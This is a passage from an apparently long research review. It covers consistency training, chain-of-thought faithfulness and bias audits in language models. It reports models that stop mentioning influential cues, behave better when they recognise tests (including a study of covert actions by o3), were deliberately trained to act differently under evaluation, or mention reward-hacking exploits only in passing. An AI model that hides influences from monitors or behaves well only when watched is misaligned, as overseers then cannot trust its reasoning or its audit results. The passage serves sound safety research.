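BCT discourages mentions directly, because the saved response contains none. Rate matching can affect them only through the reward for the answer.

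Suppose the model in the 40% example mentions the cue in half of the responses that follow it and half of those that don't. Among 100 responses, the average reward for a mention is then (20 × −0.21 + 30 × 0.14) / 50 = 0, so training makes mentions neither more nor less common. If the model mentions the cue only when it follows it, every mention gets a reward of −0.21, and mentions will become rarer. If it mentions the cue only to reject it, every mention gets +0.14, and mentions will become more common.

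### The test for hidden cues

Imran and colleagues trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and let both write out their reasoning. The training cue was a short argument for a wrong option. They presented it in the prompt as someone else's argument and told the model not to let it bias the answer.

They then tested the models on this cue and five others:

- a user's suggested answer
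- an irrelevant "fun fact" about one option
- a wrong answer planted in the model's own earlier turn
- worked examples with wrong answers
- worked examples in which a black square marked the right option, followed by a question in which it marked a wrong one

For each test question, they collected one response with the cue and one without. They counted mentions of the cue only on questions where adding it had switched the answer to the cued option, because a fall in mentions across all questions could mean that the training had worked and the cue was changing fewer answers.

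| | BCT, gpt-oss-20b | BCT, Llama | Rate matching, gpt-oss-20b | Rate matching, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Follows the training cue** | Less | Less | Less, but a smaller drop than BCT | Less, but a smaller drop than BCT |
| **Follows the other cues, on average** | No clear change | Less | Less | Less, about the same drop as BCT |
| **Mentions the training cue** | Less | Less | Less | No clear change |
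| **Mentions the other cues, on average** | Less | Less | More | No clear change |

BCT made both models less likely to mention the cues that still changed their answers, including cues that were not in the training data. Rate matching largely avoided this, except that gpt-oss-20b mentioned the training cue less often after rate matching. The model may have mentioned that cue mainly when following it, as in the example above, but the published rates aren't enough to confirm this.

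The result for gpt-oss-20b under BCT is the most worrying. On average, the model followed the other cues about as often as before but mentioned them less. BCT did make it follow one of those cues, the planted earlier answer, significantly more often.

To check that BCT itself was responsible, the researchers also trained copies of the models to answer consistently across two identical questions without cues. These copies mentioned cues about as often as the original models did. When the researchers trained on two kinds of cue instead of one, mentions again fell sharply under BCT and much less under rate matching.

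Chua and colleagues could not have seen this effect clearly, because GPT-3.5 rarely mentioned cues even before BCT. After BCT, the rate at which it mentioned a user's suggestion fell from 4% to 0%, and the rate at which it mentioned an argument rose from 4% to 6%.

### Other explanations for the missing mentions

Chance could produce some of the fall in mentions, so the fall does not prove that the model has learned to leave cues out. The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, and the original models got only 11% and 13% of them right without a cue. A model that is mostly guessing will often give different answers to the same question, and sometimes the new answer will happen to be the cued one. If it guessed evenly among five options, 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of questions would count as switched even if the cue had no effect.

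As training reduces the number of switches caused by the cue, accidental switches pull down the mention rate. Suppose a model switches its answer on 40 questions, 30 because of the cue and 10 by chance, and mentions the cue in half of the 30. Its mention rate is 15 out of 40, or 38%. Training then cuts the switches caused by the cue to 6, while chance still produces 10. If the model still mentions the cue in half of the cases where it caused the switch, the mention rate halves to 3 out of 16, or 19%, even though the model is as open about the cue's influence as before.

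Chance would also move answers away from the cued option, but Imran and colleagues found few such switches compared with switches toward it. This suggests that the cue caused most of the switches toward it. The proportion caused by the cue could still have changed after training, especially for the cue used in training, where BCT removed the most cue-caused switches.

Training may also have stopped the cue from working on the same questions where the model used to mention it. Suppose a model follows a cue on 40 questions and mentions it on 10 of them. If training stops the cue from working on 20 questions, including those 10, the mention rate drops from 25% to zero, even though the model is no less open about the cue on the 20 questions that remain. To check for this, one could take the questions where the cue still works after training and measure how often the original model mentioned it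 on them. The published rates instead compare different sets of questions before and after training.

Which of these happened makes little difference to someone monitoring the trained model, because the remaining influence is harder to see either way. But a model that has learned not to mention cues may also fail to mention new influences, which would not happen if training had only removed the most obvious cases of influence.

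The comparison with rate matching helps to separate these explanations. On Llama, both methods reduced the effect of the untrained cues by about the same amount, so accidental switches should make up a similar share of what was left, but only BCT reduced mentions. On gpt-oss-20b, BCT did not reduce the average effect of the untrained cues, which makes it less likely that mentions fell because BCT had fixed the openly mentioned cases. The two methods could still have fixed different questions. Even so, the fall in mentions of the untrained cues is fairly good evidence that BCT teaches models to leave cues unmentioned. The fall for the training cue is weaker evidence, because BCT also had its largest effect on behavior there.

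Another problem is that the researchers defined a mention leniently, counting any text that would make no sense without the cue. "The argument for B overlooks the second premise" would count, although it doesn't say that the cue influenced the answer. This definition makes the result for BCT more convincing, since even indirect references became rarer, but the result for rate matching is less reassuring because a model could keep referring to a cue while no longer admitting that the cue affected its answer. A monitor that didn't know which cue to look for would also catch fewer of these references than the researchers did.

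The significance tests probably also make the results look a little more certain than they are, because they pool the answers of three copies of each model, trained at different learning rates, as if the copies had answered separate questions. Both models are also small by current standards.

### Whether the cue loses its influence

Fewer mentions would matter much less if consistency training reliably removed the cue's influence. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta and colleagues tested this with BCT, ACT, rate matching and a fourth method that matches the model's attention, or how strongly it draws on each part of the prompt. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,213 questions, always with a suggested answer before the question. Because the models wrote no reasoning, the experiment could not measure how often they mentioned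 the cue.

The table shows how often a misleading cue made a model switch to the cued wrong answer on questions it got right without a cue.

| | Gemma, training cue | Gemma, five other cues | Llama, training cue | Llama, five other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 49% | 55% | 56% | 42% |
| **BCT** | 12% | 42% | 35% | 42% |
| **ACT** | 24% | 48% | 24% | 33% |
| **Attention matching** | 26% | 49% | 27% | 35% |
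| **Rate matching** | 9% | 28% | 4% | 19% |

Every method weakened the effect of the cue used in training, but the other cues kept much of theirs. BCT strengthened one of them. After BCT on suggested answers, Gemma followed misleading arguments 82% of the time, up from 74%, and Llama did so 74% of the time, up from 51%. BCT had also made gpt-oss-20b more likely to follow a planted answer in Imran and colleagues' experiment, so a developer who uses BCT to reduce one cue's influence should check that it hasn't increased the influence of others.

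Rate matching did best, but some of its apparent success on Gemma came from the model favoring one answer. After training, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions without a cue. A model that tends to answer D regardless of the prompt will seem to resist every cue that points to another letter. At higher learning rates, Gemma gave the same letter almost every time, which makes the rates with and without a cue match. A loan model could similarly equalize its approval rates by approving everyone. Imran and colleagues describe an optional reward that keeps each rate without the cue near its starting value, but they did not use it in their experiments.

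The methods also failed to teach the models when to follow a cue. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong without a cue and added a cue to either the right answer or a different wrong one. The original models followed each kind more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the drops were nearly equal. Depending on the method and the model, the drop for correct cues ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong cues.

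This follows because each method gives its best score to a model that ignores the cue. About 80% of the training cues were wrong. Even when the cue was right, the BCT target often disagreed with it, because the target was the model's own answer, which was often wrong. Gemma's target disagreed with the cue on 144 of the 239 questions where the cue was correct.

The researchers tried to fix BCT by choosing better targets. In one version, they kept the model's own answer when it was right, replaced it with the correct answer when the cue was right and the model was wrong, and discarded the remaining questions. The trained model kept more of its response to correct cues but resisted misleading cues less.

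### The effect of moving the cue

In training, the cue had always come before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching reduced the cue's original effect by less than a tenth. With the cue at the end, Llama trained with BCT followed it more often than the original model did.

The researchers compared wordings and positions that the original model had followed about equally often, to rule out the possibility that cues near the end are simply stronger. ACT on Llama still removed 82% of the cue's effect when the cue came before the answer options, but only 17% when it came after them. Moving the cue weakened rate matching on Llama the least.

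A developer can partly solve this by varying the cue's position during training, as Chua and colleagues had done. BCT then worked on both models when the cue came at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it became only half as effective when the cue came first.

An audit that kept the cue in the same position as in training would have missed the problem. The difficulty would be greater with religion, because an applicant's religion can appear anywhere in an application and in many forms.

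### The route from the cue to the answer

Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models to see whether training had removed the mechanism by which a cue influences the answer. The same group had earlier traced this mechanism to a few attention heads, the components that move information from one part of the text to another. Some of these heads pick up the cued letter, and others pass it to the position where the model writes its answer.

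The researchers took each question that a trained model got right without the cue and wrong with it. They ran the model on the question with the cue again, but reset these heads to their values from the run without it. If the model then gave the right answer, the error must have depended on those heads. Resetting them corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, depending on the method and the model, an effect similar to that in the original models. Resetting randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

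The mechanism was therefore still present and in use. Another experiment suggests how the trained models resisted the cue. The researchers copied the attention weights from one block of a trained model's layers into the original model. For ACT and attention matching, copying either block of layers before the mechanism reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrected answers, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. These methods seem to weaken the cue before it reaches the heads that would pass it on. If so, a cue that the earlier layers don't weaken, perhaps because it appears in a new place, can still affect the answer through the same mechanism.

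This finding is mainly evidence against the idea that training on one cue had given the models a general resistance to cues. It doesn't show that the models were hiding anything, and a mechanism that no cue could activate would do no harm. Most of the errors that the researchers corrected came from the five cues outside the training data, so it is not surprising that those errors still depended on the original heads.

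The resistance did not prove especially fragile. After 125 steps of further training on harmless instructions, the Gemma models lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement on the training cue, but the same training also made the original model follow cues more often. Once the researchers subtracted that increase, the loss was too small to distinguish from random variation between runs.

The researchers had written down their predictions in advance, and 14 of the 27 they scored came true. Those included that every method would weaken correct cues and that Llama's remaining errors would still depend on the same heads.

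### Consistency with a bad answer

All of these methods use the model's own behavior without the cue as the standard, so they can only be as good as that behavior. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani tested what happens when that behavior is bad by training open models to misbehave and then applying consistency training. The changes below are in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs for each combination.

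| Misbehavior | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored** | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| **Broad misbehavior after training on, for example, risky financial advice** | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| **Agreeing with users' wrong answers** | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The increase was statistically significant under ACT but not under BCT. Irpan and colleagues had found that both methods reduced the tendency to agree with users. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before this training. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, which mostly answered properly when the prompt contained no cue. Africa and Mani's models often misbehaved even without a cue, so training copied the bad behavior to the cued prompts.

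The problem may be smaller for models that have already had ordinary chatbot training. In Africa and Mani's tests of a wider set of consistency methods, agreement with wrong answers rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without that training and hardly changed in those with it. They did not measure whether the models mentioned what had influenced them.

A developer training a model for a lender could make the same mistake without noticing. Suppose the developer deletes the sentence about an applicant's religion and treats the model's decision on the rest of the application as unbiased. If the application still names a religious charity, that decision may already be biased. Training the model to make the same decision on the full application would preserve any bias, and an audit comparing the two versions would find no difference.

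### Making the cue useless for earning reward

A developer with an answer key does not need to rely on the model's own behavior. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small models on two-option questions, each with a claim about what most people choose. The claim was right half the time, so a model could not improve its accuracy by following or opposing it.

They used reinforcement learning, giving the model 0.1 points for a readable format and 1 point for a correct answer. When the claim was wrong, the model gained another 0.5 for resisting it and lost 0.5 for following it. When the claim was right, the model lost 0.3 for rejecting it and gained nothing extra for agreeing. The totals for a response in the proper format are as follows.

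| | Claim is wrong | Claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| **Incorrect answer** | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The claim carries no information, but the rewards slightly favor choosing against it. A model that always followed the claim would average 0.35 points, while one that always chose the opposite would average 0.7. A model that got every question right would average 1.35. An unsure model would score best by choosing the claimed option only when it is at least 61% confident that the option is right.

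The extra points for resisting or following the claim seem to account for much of the improvement. Without training, Qwen3-4B kept the same answer 63.6% of the time when the researchers added a wrong claim. Training with the full reward raised this to 80.0%, but training without the extra points raised it only to 65.8%. Balancing right and wrong claims also mattered. When Wang and colleagues trained only on wrong claims, the model became more likely to reject right ones too. It kept its answer 84.2% of the time when the claim was wrong, but only 71.2% of the time when the claim was right, down from 90.4%.

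With balanced claims, accuracy changed as follows. The appeals to authority, such as "experts recommend option B", played no part in training.

| Qwen3-4B accuracy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **No cue** | 77.0% | 84.4% |
| **Correct claim about the majority** | 83.8% | 91.9% |
| **Wrong claim about the majority** | 70.1% | 83.3% |
| **Correct appeal to authority** | 82.5% | 87.9% |
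| **Wrong appeal to authority** | 73.1% | 75.6% |

Some of the improvement came from the model getting better at the questions themselves. A wrong claim about the majority lowered the model's accuracy by 6.9 points before training and 1.1 afterward, compared with questions without a cue. This is a better result than BCT or ACT had in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, because the model resisted wrong cues without losing the benefit of correct ones, though the models and questions were different.

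The benefit carried over less clearly to appeals to authority. By the same comparison, a wrong appeal lowered accuracy by 3.9 points before training and 8.8 afterward, although the share of answers that stayed the same rose slightly, from 68.5% to 72.9%. In a separate test with only correct appeals, the appeal raised accuracy by 7.3 points before training and 12.7 afterward. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to check such claims instead of rejecting them, but a model that had simply become more deferential to experts would have shown the same gain.

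A lender would find this method harder to use than BCT, because loan applications don't come with correct answers. The lender could use past repayment instead, and balance the data so that religion did not predict repayment. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, and the model learned to convey it through tone.

Wang and colleagues examined 50 chains of thought for each method. The trained model openly disagreed with the cue and gave reasons in 78% of its chains, compared with 8% for the original model. In these cases the model had mostly resisted the cue, so they don't show what it writes when a cue still changes its answer. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the model mentioned the cue when that happened.

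They also fine-tuned a copy of the model to imitate written examples of good reasoning. That copy used the language of independent thinking in 89% of its chains of thought but gave a reasoned disagreement in only 5%. On a physics question where an authority recommended a wrong answer, it wrote "I should not let external authority influence my independent judgment", then chose that answer without working through any physics. A monitor that relied on this sentence would have concluded that the recommendation had no influence.

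## Models that pass a bias test and keep the bias elsewhere

Some of Gupta and colleagues' models learned to resist cues before the question but still followed cues at the end of the prompt. A loan model could similarly pass an audit by treating applicants alike when a sentence states their religion, yet still treat them differently when the application only hints at it.

Such a gap can arise in more than one way. Suppose a model favors one group by 10 percentage points, both on the kind of case an audit uses and on other cases. The developer then trains the model until it shows no bias in the audit.

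| | Bias on audited cases | Bias on other cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 10 points | 10 points |
| **After training that removed the bias** | 0 | 0 |
| **After training that did not reach the other cases** | 0 | 10 points |
| **After training that made the other cases worse** | 0 | 15 points |

Tests of the trained model could reveal the remaining bias, but only a comparison with the model before training could show whether training had increased it. An increase wouldn't prove that the model had learned to hide its bias, because training on one task often changes behavior on others as a side effect.

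### Opinions about a group and reactions to its dialect

An early study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), compared what models said about African Americans with how they reacted to African American English. The researchers gave models tweets in this dialect and in standard American English. Many came in pairs with the same meaning, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up" and another beginning "I am so happy". Using prompts that never mentioned race, they then measured how strongly the models associated each speaker with adjectives like "lazy" or "intelligent".

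The study covered 12 versions of five models, all now very old. Asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 favored words like "passionate" and "intelligent". For speakers of African American English, its top adjectives included "suspicious" and "aggressive". The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English.

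The researchers studied the effect of training on human feedback by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had further trained this way. In this training, people rate a model's responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The table shows how favorable each model's top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **African Americans, when asked directly** | −0.22 | 1.05 |
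| **Speakers of the dialect** | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The version in *Nature*, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, omits the minus sign from the first number, but the reported test statistic fits only the negative value.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback training teaches models to mask their racism. A simpler explanation fits their numbers at least as well, that training improved the direct answers without affecting the reactions to dialect. They note in the *Nature* article that common feedback datasets had no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. The comparison used nine prompts for each model, so the change of 0.12 in the bottom row has a margin of error of about 0.46, which can't rule out a moderate change in either direction. The two models may also have differed in other ways.

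### Word associations

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in models that had passed the standard bias tests of the time. When a question didn't give enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. But when the researchers asked it to write "black" or "white" after each word in a list, in one example it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

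When this test pairs career and family words with Ben or Julia, for example, the score is the share of career words the model gives to Ben plus the share of family words it gives to Julia, minus 1. A completely stereotyped split scores 1, and an even split scores 0. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. In a later medical version of the test, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports an average score of 0.38, and 0.61 for race.

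Bai and colleagues also asked for decisions, such as which of two candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often recommended the white candidate for the executive job. It showed less bias when it judged one person at a time, which is how most loan decisions work. When the association score was one point higher, the odds of a stereotyped decision were about 2.7 times as high. But the model did the word-association task and made the decision in one prompt, so its word list may have influenced its decision.

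The researchers suggest that feedback training may have amplified bias in side-by-side choices, because the training often relies on people comparing two responses. All eight models had gone through feedback training, so the researchers couldn't test this.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which had only learned to predict text, with the aligned version, which had further training to be helpful and avoid harm. The researchers asked each version to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". They also asked each one directly how strongly it agreed that black is related to revolver.

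| | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agrees with the stereotype when asked directly** | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| **Pairs "black" with the negative word** | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Here the measured bias fell on the direct test and rose on the indirect one, which is some evidence that training itself can widen the gap between the two. Part of the rise could be an artifact, because a base model has had little training in following instructions and may answer partly at random, which would pull its score toward 50%.

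The aligned model also seems to have read "black" and "white" as colors. Its score hardly changed, at 93.6%, when the prompt stated that they were colors. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the score fell to 38.5%, slightly against the stereotype. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2% when they replaced the model's internal representation of the two words with one taken from a text about race.

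Sun and colleagues' explanation is that alignment taught the model to suppress stereotypes about race, but also made it less likely to recognize race when the wording was ambiguous. If so, the model had learned a restraint that worked only when the topic was obvious, and it wasn't concealing a racial judgment.

Writing out its reasoning might let a model notice what a task is about. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on 15 of the stereotypes, with and without reasoning.

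| Average bias score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with)** | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is more informative than the OpenAI one because it compares a single model with and without reasoning. Averaged over the models, reasoning reduced the link between race and guilt the most and left scores almost unchanged on the skin tone test, which used words like "dark" and "light". It also had no significant effect on associations unrelated to social groups, such as pairing "cause" with unpleasant words and "restore" with pleasant ones.

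This pattern suggests that reasoning doesn't weaken associations in general, and more likely helps some models apply what they have learned about stereotypes when they can tell a stereotype is involved. Apsel and Jones warn that the reasoning models may just score better on this test and remain biased in subtler ways. They didn't examine the models' reasoning, which might have shown whether the models had identified the task as a bias test.

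### Hiring decisions with realistic detail

A similar gap appears in hiring decisions, between simple and realistic versions of the same task. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés and changed the names to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. In the simple version, four open models showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points in whom they would interview.

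The researchers then added material an employer might include, such as Meta's name, a job location and a description of the company's culture. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The added material included language about diversity, but the bias was about as large after the researchers removed that language.

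Asking these three models to reason first made the gap disappear. It came back when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, though that test used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone. In one setting where Claude Sonnet 4 was biased, its decision flipped on 63 résumés, but race and gender never appeared in its reasoning as factors.

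Some of the difference between plain and realistic prompts could come from how many candidates are near the borderline. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve, and it gives one group a boost of a tenth of a standard deviation. If it accepts about half of all candidates, the boost creates a gap of about 4 points. If it accepts 98%, the same boost creates a gap of only 0.5 points. A lenient hiring test can therefore make a biased model look fair, even if the boost is as large as in a strict test. A developer can check for this by comparing the overall acceptance rates for the two kinds of prompt.

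Karvonen and Marks compared prompts given to finished models and had no measurements from before training, so we can learn little from their experiment about what training did. They showed that an instruction not to discriminate can work in one setting and fail in another. A model trained to pass only the plain test might fail in the same way, but that is an inference. The models they tested are also no longer current. Vohra and Ravikiran found that newer models treated Black and white names almost equally, which is encouraging, and their test would be worth repeating with a real employer's materials.

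Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the influence by editing the models' activations. They averaged the activations for texts about Black and white people and used the difference to find a direction, *u*, that tracked race. They found another for gender in the same way. During each hiring decision, they changed every activation *v* to

v − (v · u − b) u

where *u* has length 1 and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. Every activation then has the same neutral position, *b*, in that direction, whichever group the text suggests.

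The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting the researchers tested, and usually to below 1. It lowered accuracy on MMLU exam questions by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The researchers had found the directions using a separate set of simple artificial cases, yet the edit also worked when a résumé suggested race only through a college alumni group. This is better evidence of removal than passing a test on names alone, because the influence weakened on a kind of clue the researchers had not used to build the edit.

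### Tests that a model recognizes

Realistic detail may also make a test harder to recognize. If a developer trains only on cases that look like audits, a model that is always fair earns the same reward as one that is fair only on those cases. The second model would resemble the emissions software that recognized laboratory tests. If the loan model recognized 90% of audit cases and ignored religion in those, its true gap of 3.7 points would appear in the audit as about 0.4 points, which is far too small for the audit to detect reliably.

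Models are fairly good at recognizing tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 records of tests and 333 of real use and asked which were which. It measured how often a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would give 50%, and the models' scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family, the newest model did best.

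These figures don't show how often a model thinks about being tested when nobody asks, or whether it then acts differently. Schoen and colleagues studied both questions in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 to consult written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction. Across 26 sets of tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often referred to being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered the reasoning to show awareness of a test, and more common when they altered it to show none.

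Schoen and colleagues therefore could not rule out that the model improved partly because it recognized the tests. They had the opening table's results for audited cases before and after training, but none from real use. The model may have become more honest in general, more honest only in situations that looked like tests, or some of each.

A test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives a stronger hint that training can contribute to the problem. *EvalDetectBench* cites Anthropic's report that the share of cases where this model said it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, describes an experiment on internal features that had become stronger during the model's alignment training, many of which related to fake or suspicious content. When researchers suppressed some of these features, the model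 mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, much like its predecessor.

So some of the improved behavior in tests depended on features that had grown during training. Training may have taught the model to behave better only when it is being evaluated. But a feature for suspicious content could also help a model recognize a real scam, and suppressing it might make the model less careful everywhere. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to suppress the same features during ordinary use and see whether behavior got worse there too.

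Models also have some ability to recognize tests before this kind of training. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found internal signals in six open models that partly separated benchmark questions from real chats. In the two Olmo models, which they could examine at each stage of training, the signal was already present in the base model, became clearer when the model learned from example responses, and then stayed about the same. The signal may partly reflect the tidy wording of benchmark questions, since the real chats also differed from them in style and topic.

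The evidence on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering a model's internal sense of being tested changed its safety-related decisions. In an Alignment Forum post, Bharadwaj describes work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open models mention being tested more often and that this makes them appear safer than they are. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which statements about being tested had little effect on what reasoning models did.

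These results can all be true if recognizing a test often affects a model without appearing in its reasoning. Heidari and colleagues found almost no relation between the internal signal on a given prompt and whether the model mentioned a test. On a set of questions about honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of test awareness. Removing a written statement about a test could therefore leave the model's recognition of the test unchanged.

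Montoya, Haskins and Adams demonstrated this in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* with models they had deliberately trained to write code differently in tests. When a task looked like an evaluation, the models more often added type hints, which are optional notes about what kind of data a program expects. The researchers then resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of being tested. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in apparent tests, and a smaller one used them 65.3 points more often.

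The researchers had built this difference into the models, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. It does show why a lender shouldn't assume that an audit reflects normal behavior just because the model doesn't mention being tested. When a model does mention it, evaluators can use that information. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being evaluated. If a developer had trained the model to stop saying so, the evaluator would have lost its reason to doubt the results, whether or not the model still recognized the tests.

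## Training models to state what influenced them

A developer can also train a model to write more about what influences it. For the loan model, the goal would be for its reasoning to mention religion whenever religion changes the decision, and only then.

Rewarding models for correct answers makes them more likely to state what influenced them, but only to a point. When Anthropic trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet this way, the rate at which it acknowledged hints rose by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, relative to its starting rates. The rates then leveled off at 28% and 20%, even with much more training. Researchers have therefore tried directly training models to admit what influenced them.

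### Writing the admission into the reasoning

Turpin and colleagues call their method verbalization fine-tuning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B exam questions with a cue toward a wrong answer, gave it the same questions without the cue, and built training examples from the comparison:

- If the cue had changed the answer and the reasoning didn't admit it, Claude Sonnet 4 took the model's reasoning from the cue-free version and edited it lightly, so that it cited the cue and ended on the cued answer.
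- If the cue had changed the answer and the reasoning did admit it, they kept the response. Llama almost never wrote one of these.
- If the answer had stayed the same, they used the cue-free reasoning, as consistency training does.

The edits start from cue-free reasoning because a cue often distorts what the model writes in its presence.

The fine-tuning covered two of seven cues: a black square next to an option and an answer planted in the model's own earlier turn. Turpin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following all seven. For comparison, they ran the same reinforcement learning on the original model and on one first trained with BCT, the consistency method that copies cue-free responses. The table gives averages for the five cues that neither the fine-tuning nor BCT had covered.

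| | Original model | After BCT | After verbalization fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before reinforcement learning** | | | |
| Follows the cue | 10% | 2.5% | Slightly over 10% |
| Names the cue when following it | 8% | 4% | 43% |
| Follows the cue without naming it, as a share of all responses | 9% | 2.5% | 6% |
| **After reinforcement learning** | | | |
| Follows the cue | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
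| Names the cue when following it | 11% | 1% | 94% |
| Follows the cue without naming it, as a share of all responses | 88% | 99% | 6% |

An audit before reinforcement learning would have ranked BCT first, because it left the least undetected influence. After reinforcement learning, the BCT model was the worst of the three, and worse than the model with no preparation. BCT had made the model less likely to follow the cue and less likely to name it, and the later reward made it follow the cue again without naming it more often. So training that removes an influence can leave a model harder to monitor if the influence returns.

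The original model, however, already followed the cue silently 88% of the time, so BCT added only 11 points. That increase may matter more than its size suggests, because the BCT model never named three of the cues after reinforcement learning, and Turpin and colleagues point out that catching even one case helps a developer find the rest.

The reward did not directly favor naming the cue, but the fine-tuned model's rate of naming it rose from 43% to 94%. Training may have reinforced naming the cue because responses that did so were more likely to give the rewarded answer. Before this stage, about 105 of 1,000 responses followed the cue, and about 45 of those named it. Another 27 or so named a cue that had made no difference. A response that named the cue therefore had about a 63% chance of giving the rewarded answer (45 of 72), compared with about 6% for one that didn't (60 of 928). The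 original model named the cue so rarely that training had little to reinforce.

The fine-tuned model also named cues it had not seen in training. When the researchers left three cues out of both stages of training, the model still learned to follow them 72% of the time, but it named them in 74% of those cases. It followed a cue without naming it in 15% of responses, compared with 63% for the original model and 66% for the BCT model.

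The admissions became less useful over time, though. After fine-tuning, most gave both the cued answer and the answer the evidence favored, but after reinforcement learning, most only noted that there was a hint. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) similarly found that when models trained by reinforcement learning mention an exploit in their reasoning, they generally do so in passing. The paper compared these models with others whose parameters stayed fixed while an algorithm searched for prompts that earned more reward. The prompts that led to frequent exploitation often described the exploit in detail, so a developer could learn about it by reading them.

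### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer without the cue

Hase and Potts's counterfactual simulation training tests admissions against the model's behavior. It repeats the following steps for up to six rounds.

1. The researchers add a cue to a question and keep a copy without it. They use six kinds of cue for training and six others only for testing.
2. The model answers both versions.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the cued question with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts what the model answered without the cue. The reasoning passes if the prediction is right.
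4. If the reasoning fails, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it. When the cue changed the answer, the rewritten version argues for the cue-free answer, announces a change of answer because of the cue, and ends on the cued answer. When the cue changed nothing, the rewritten version notes that. The copy has ten attempts to produce something that passes.
5. Training makes passing responses more likely and failing ones less likely.

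The last step minimizes

loss = −R log P(passing response) − 0.4 R log(1 − P(failing response))

where R is the weight of the example. To set it, the simulator also makes a prediction from the answer alone. If seeing the reasoning turns a wrong prediction into a right one, or the reverse, the example gets a weight of 5, which is more than other examples get.

The researchers score the trained model with the geometric mean mentioned earlier:

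G-mean = √(hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

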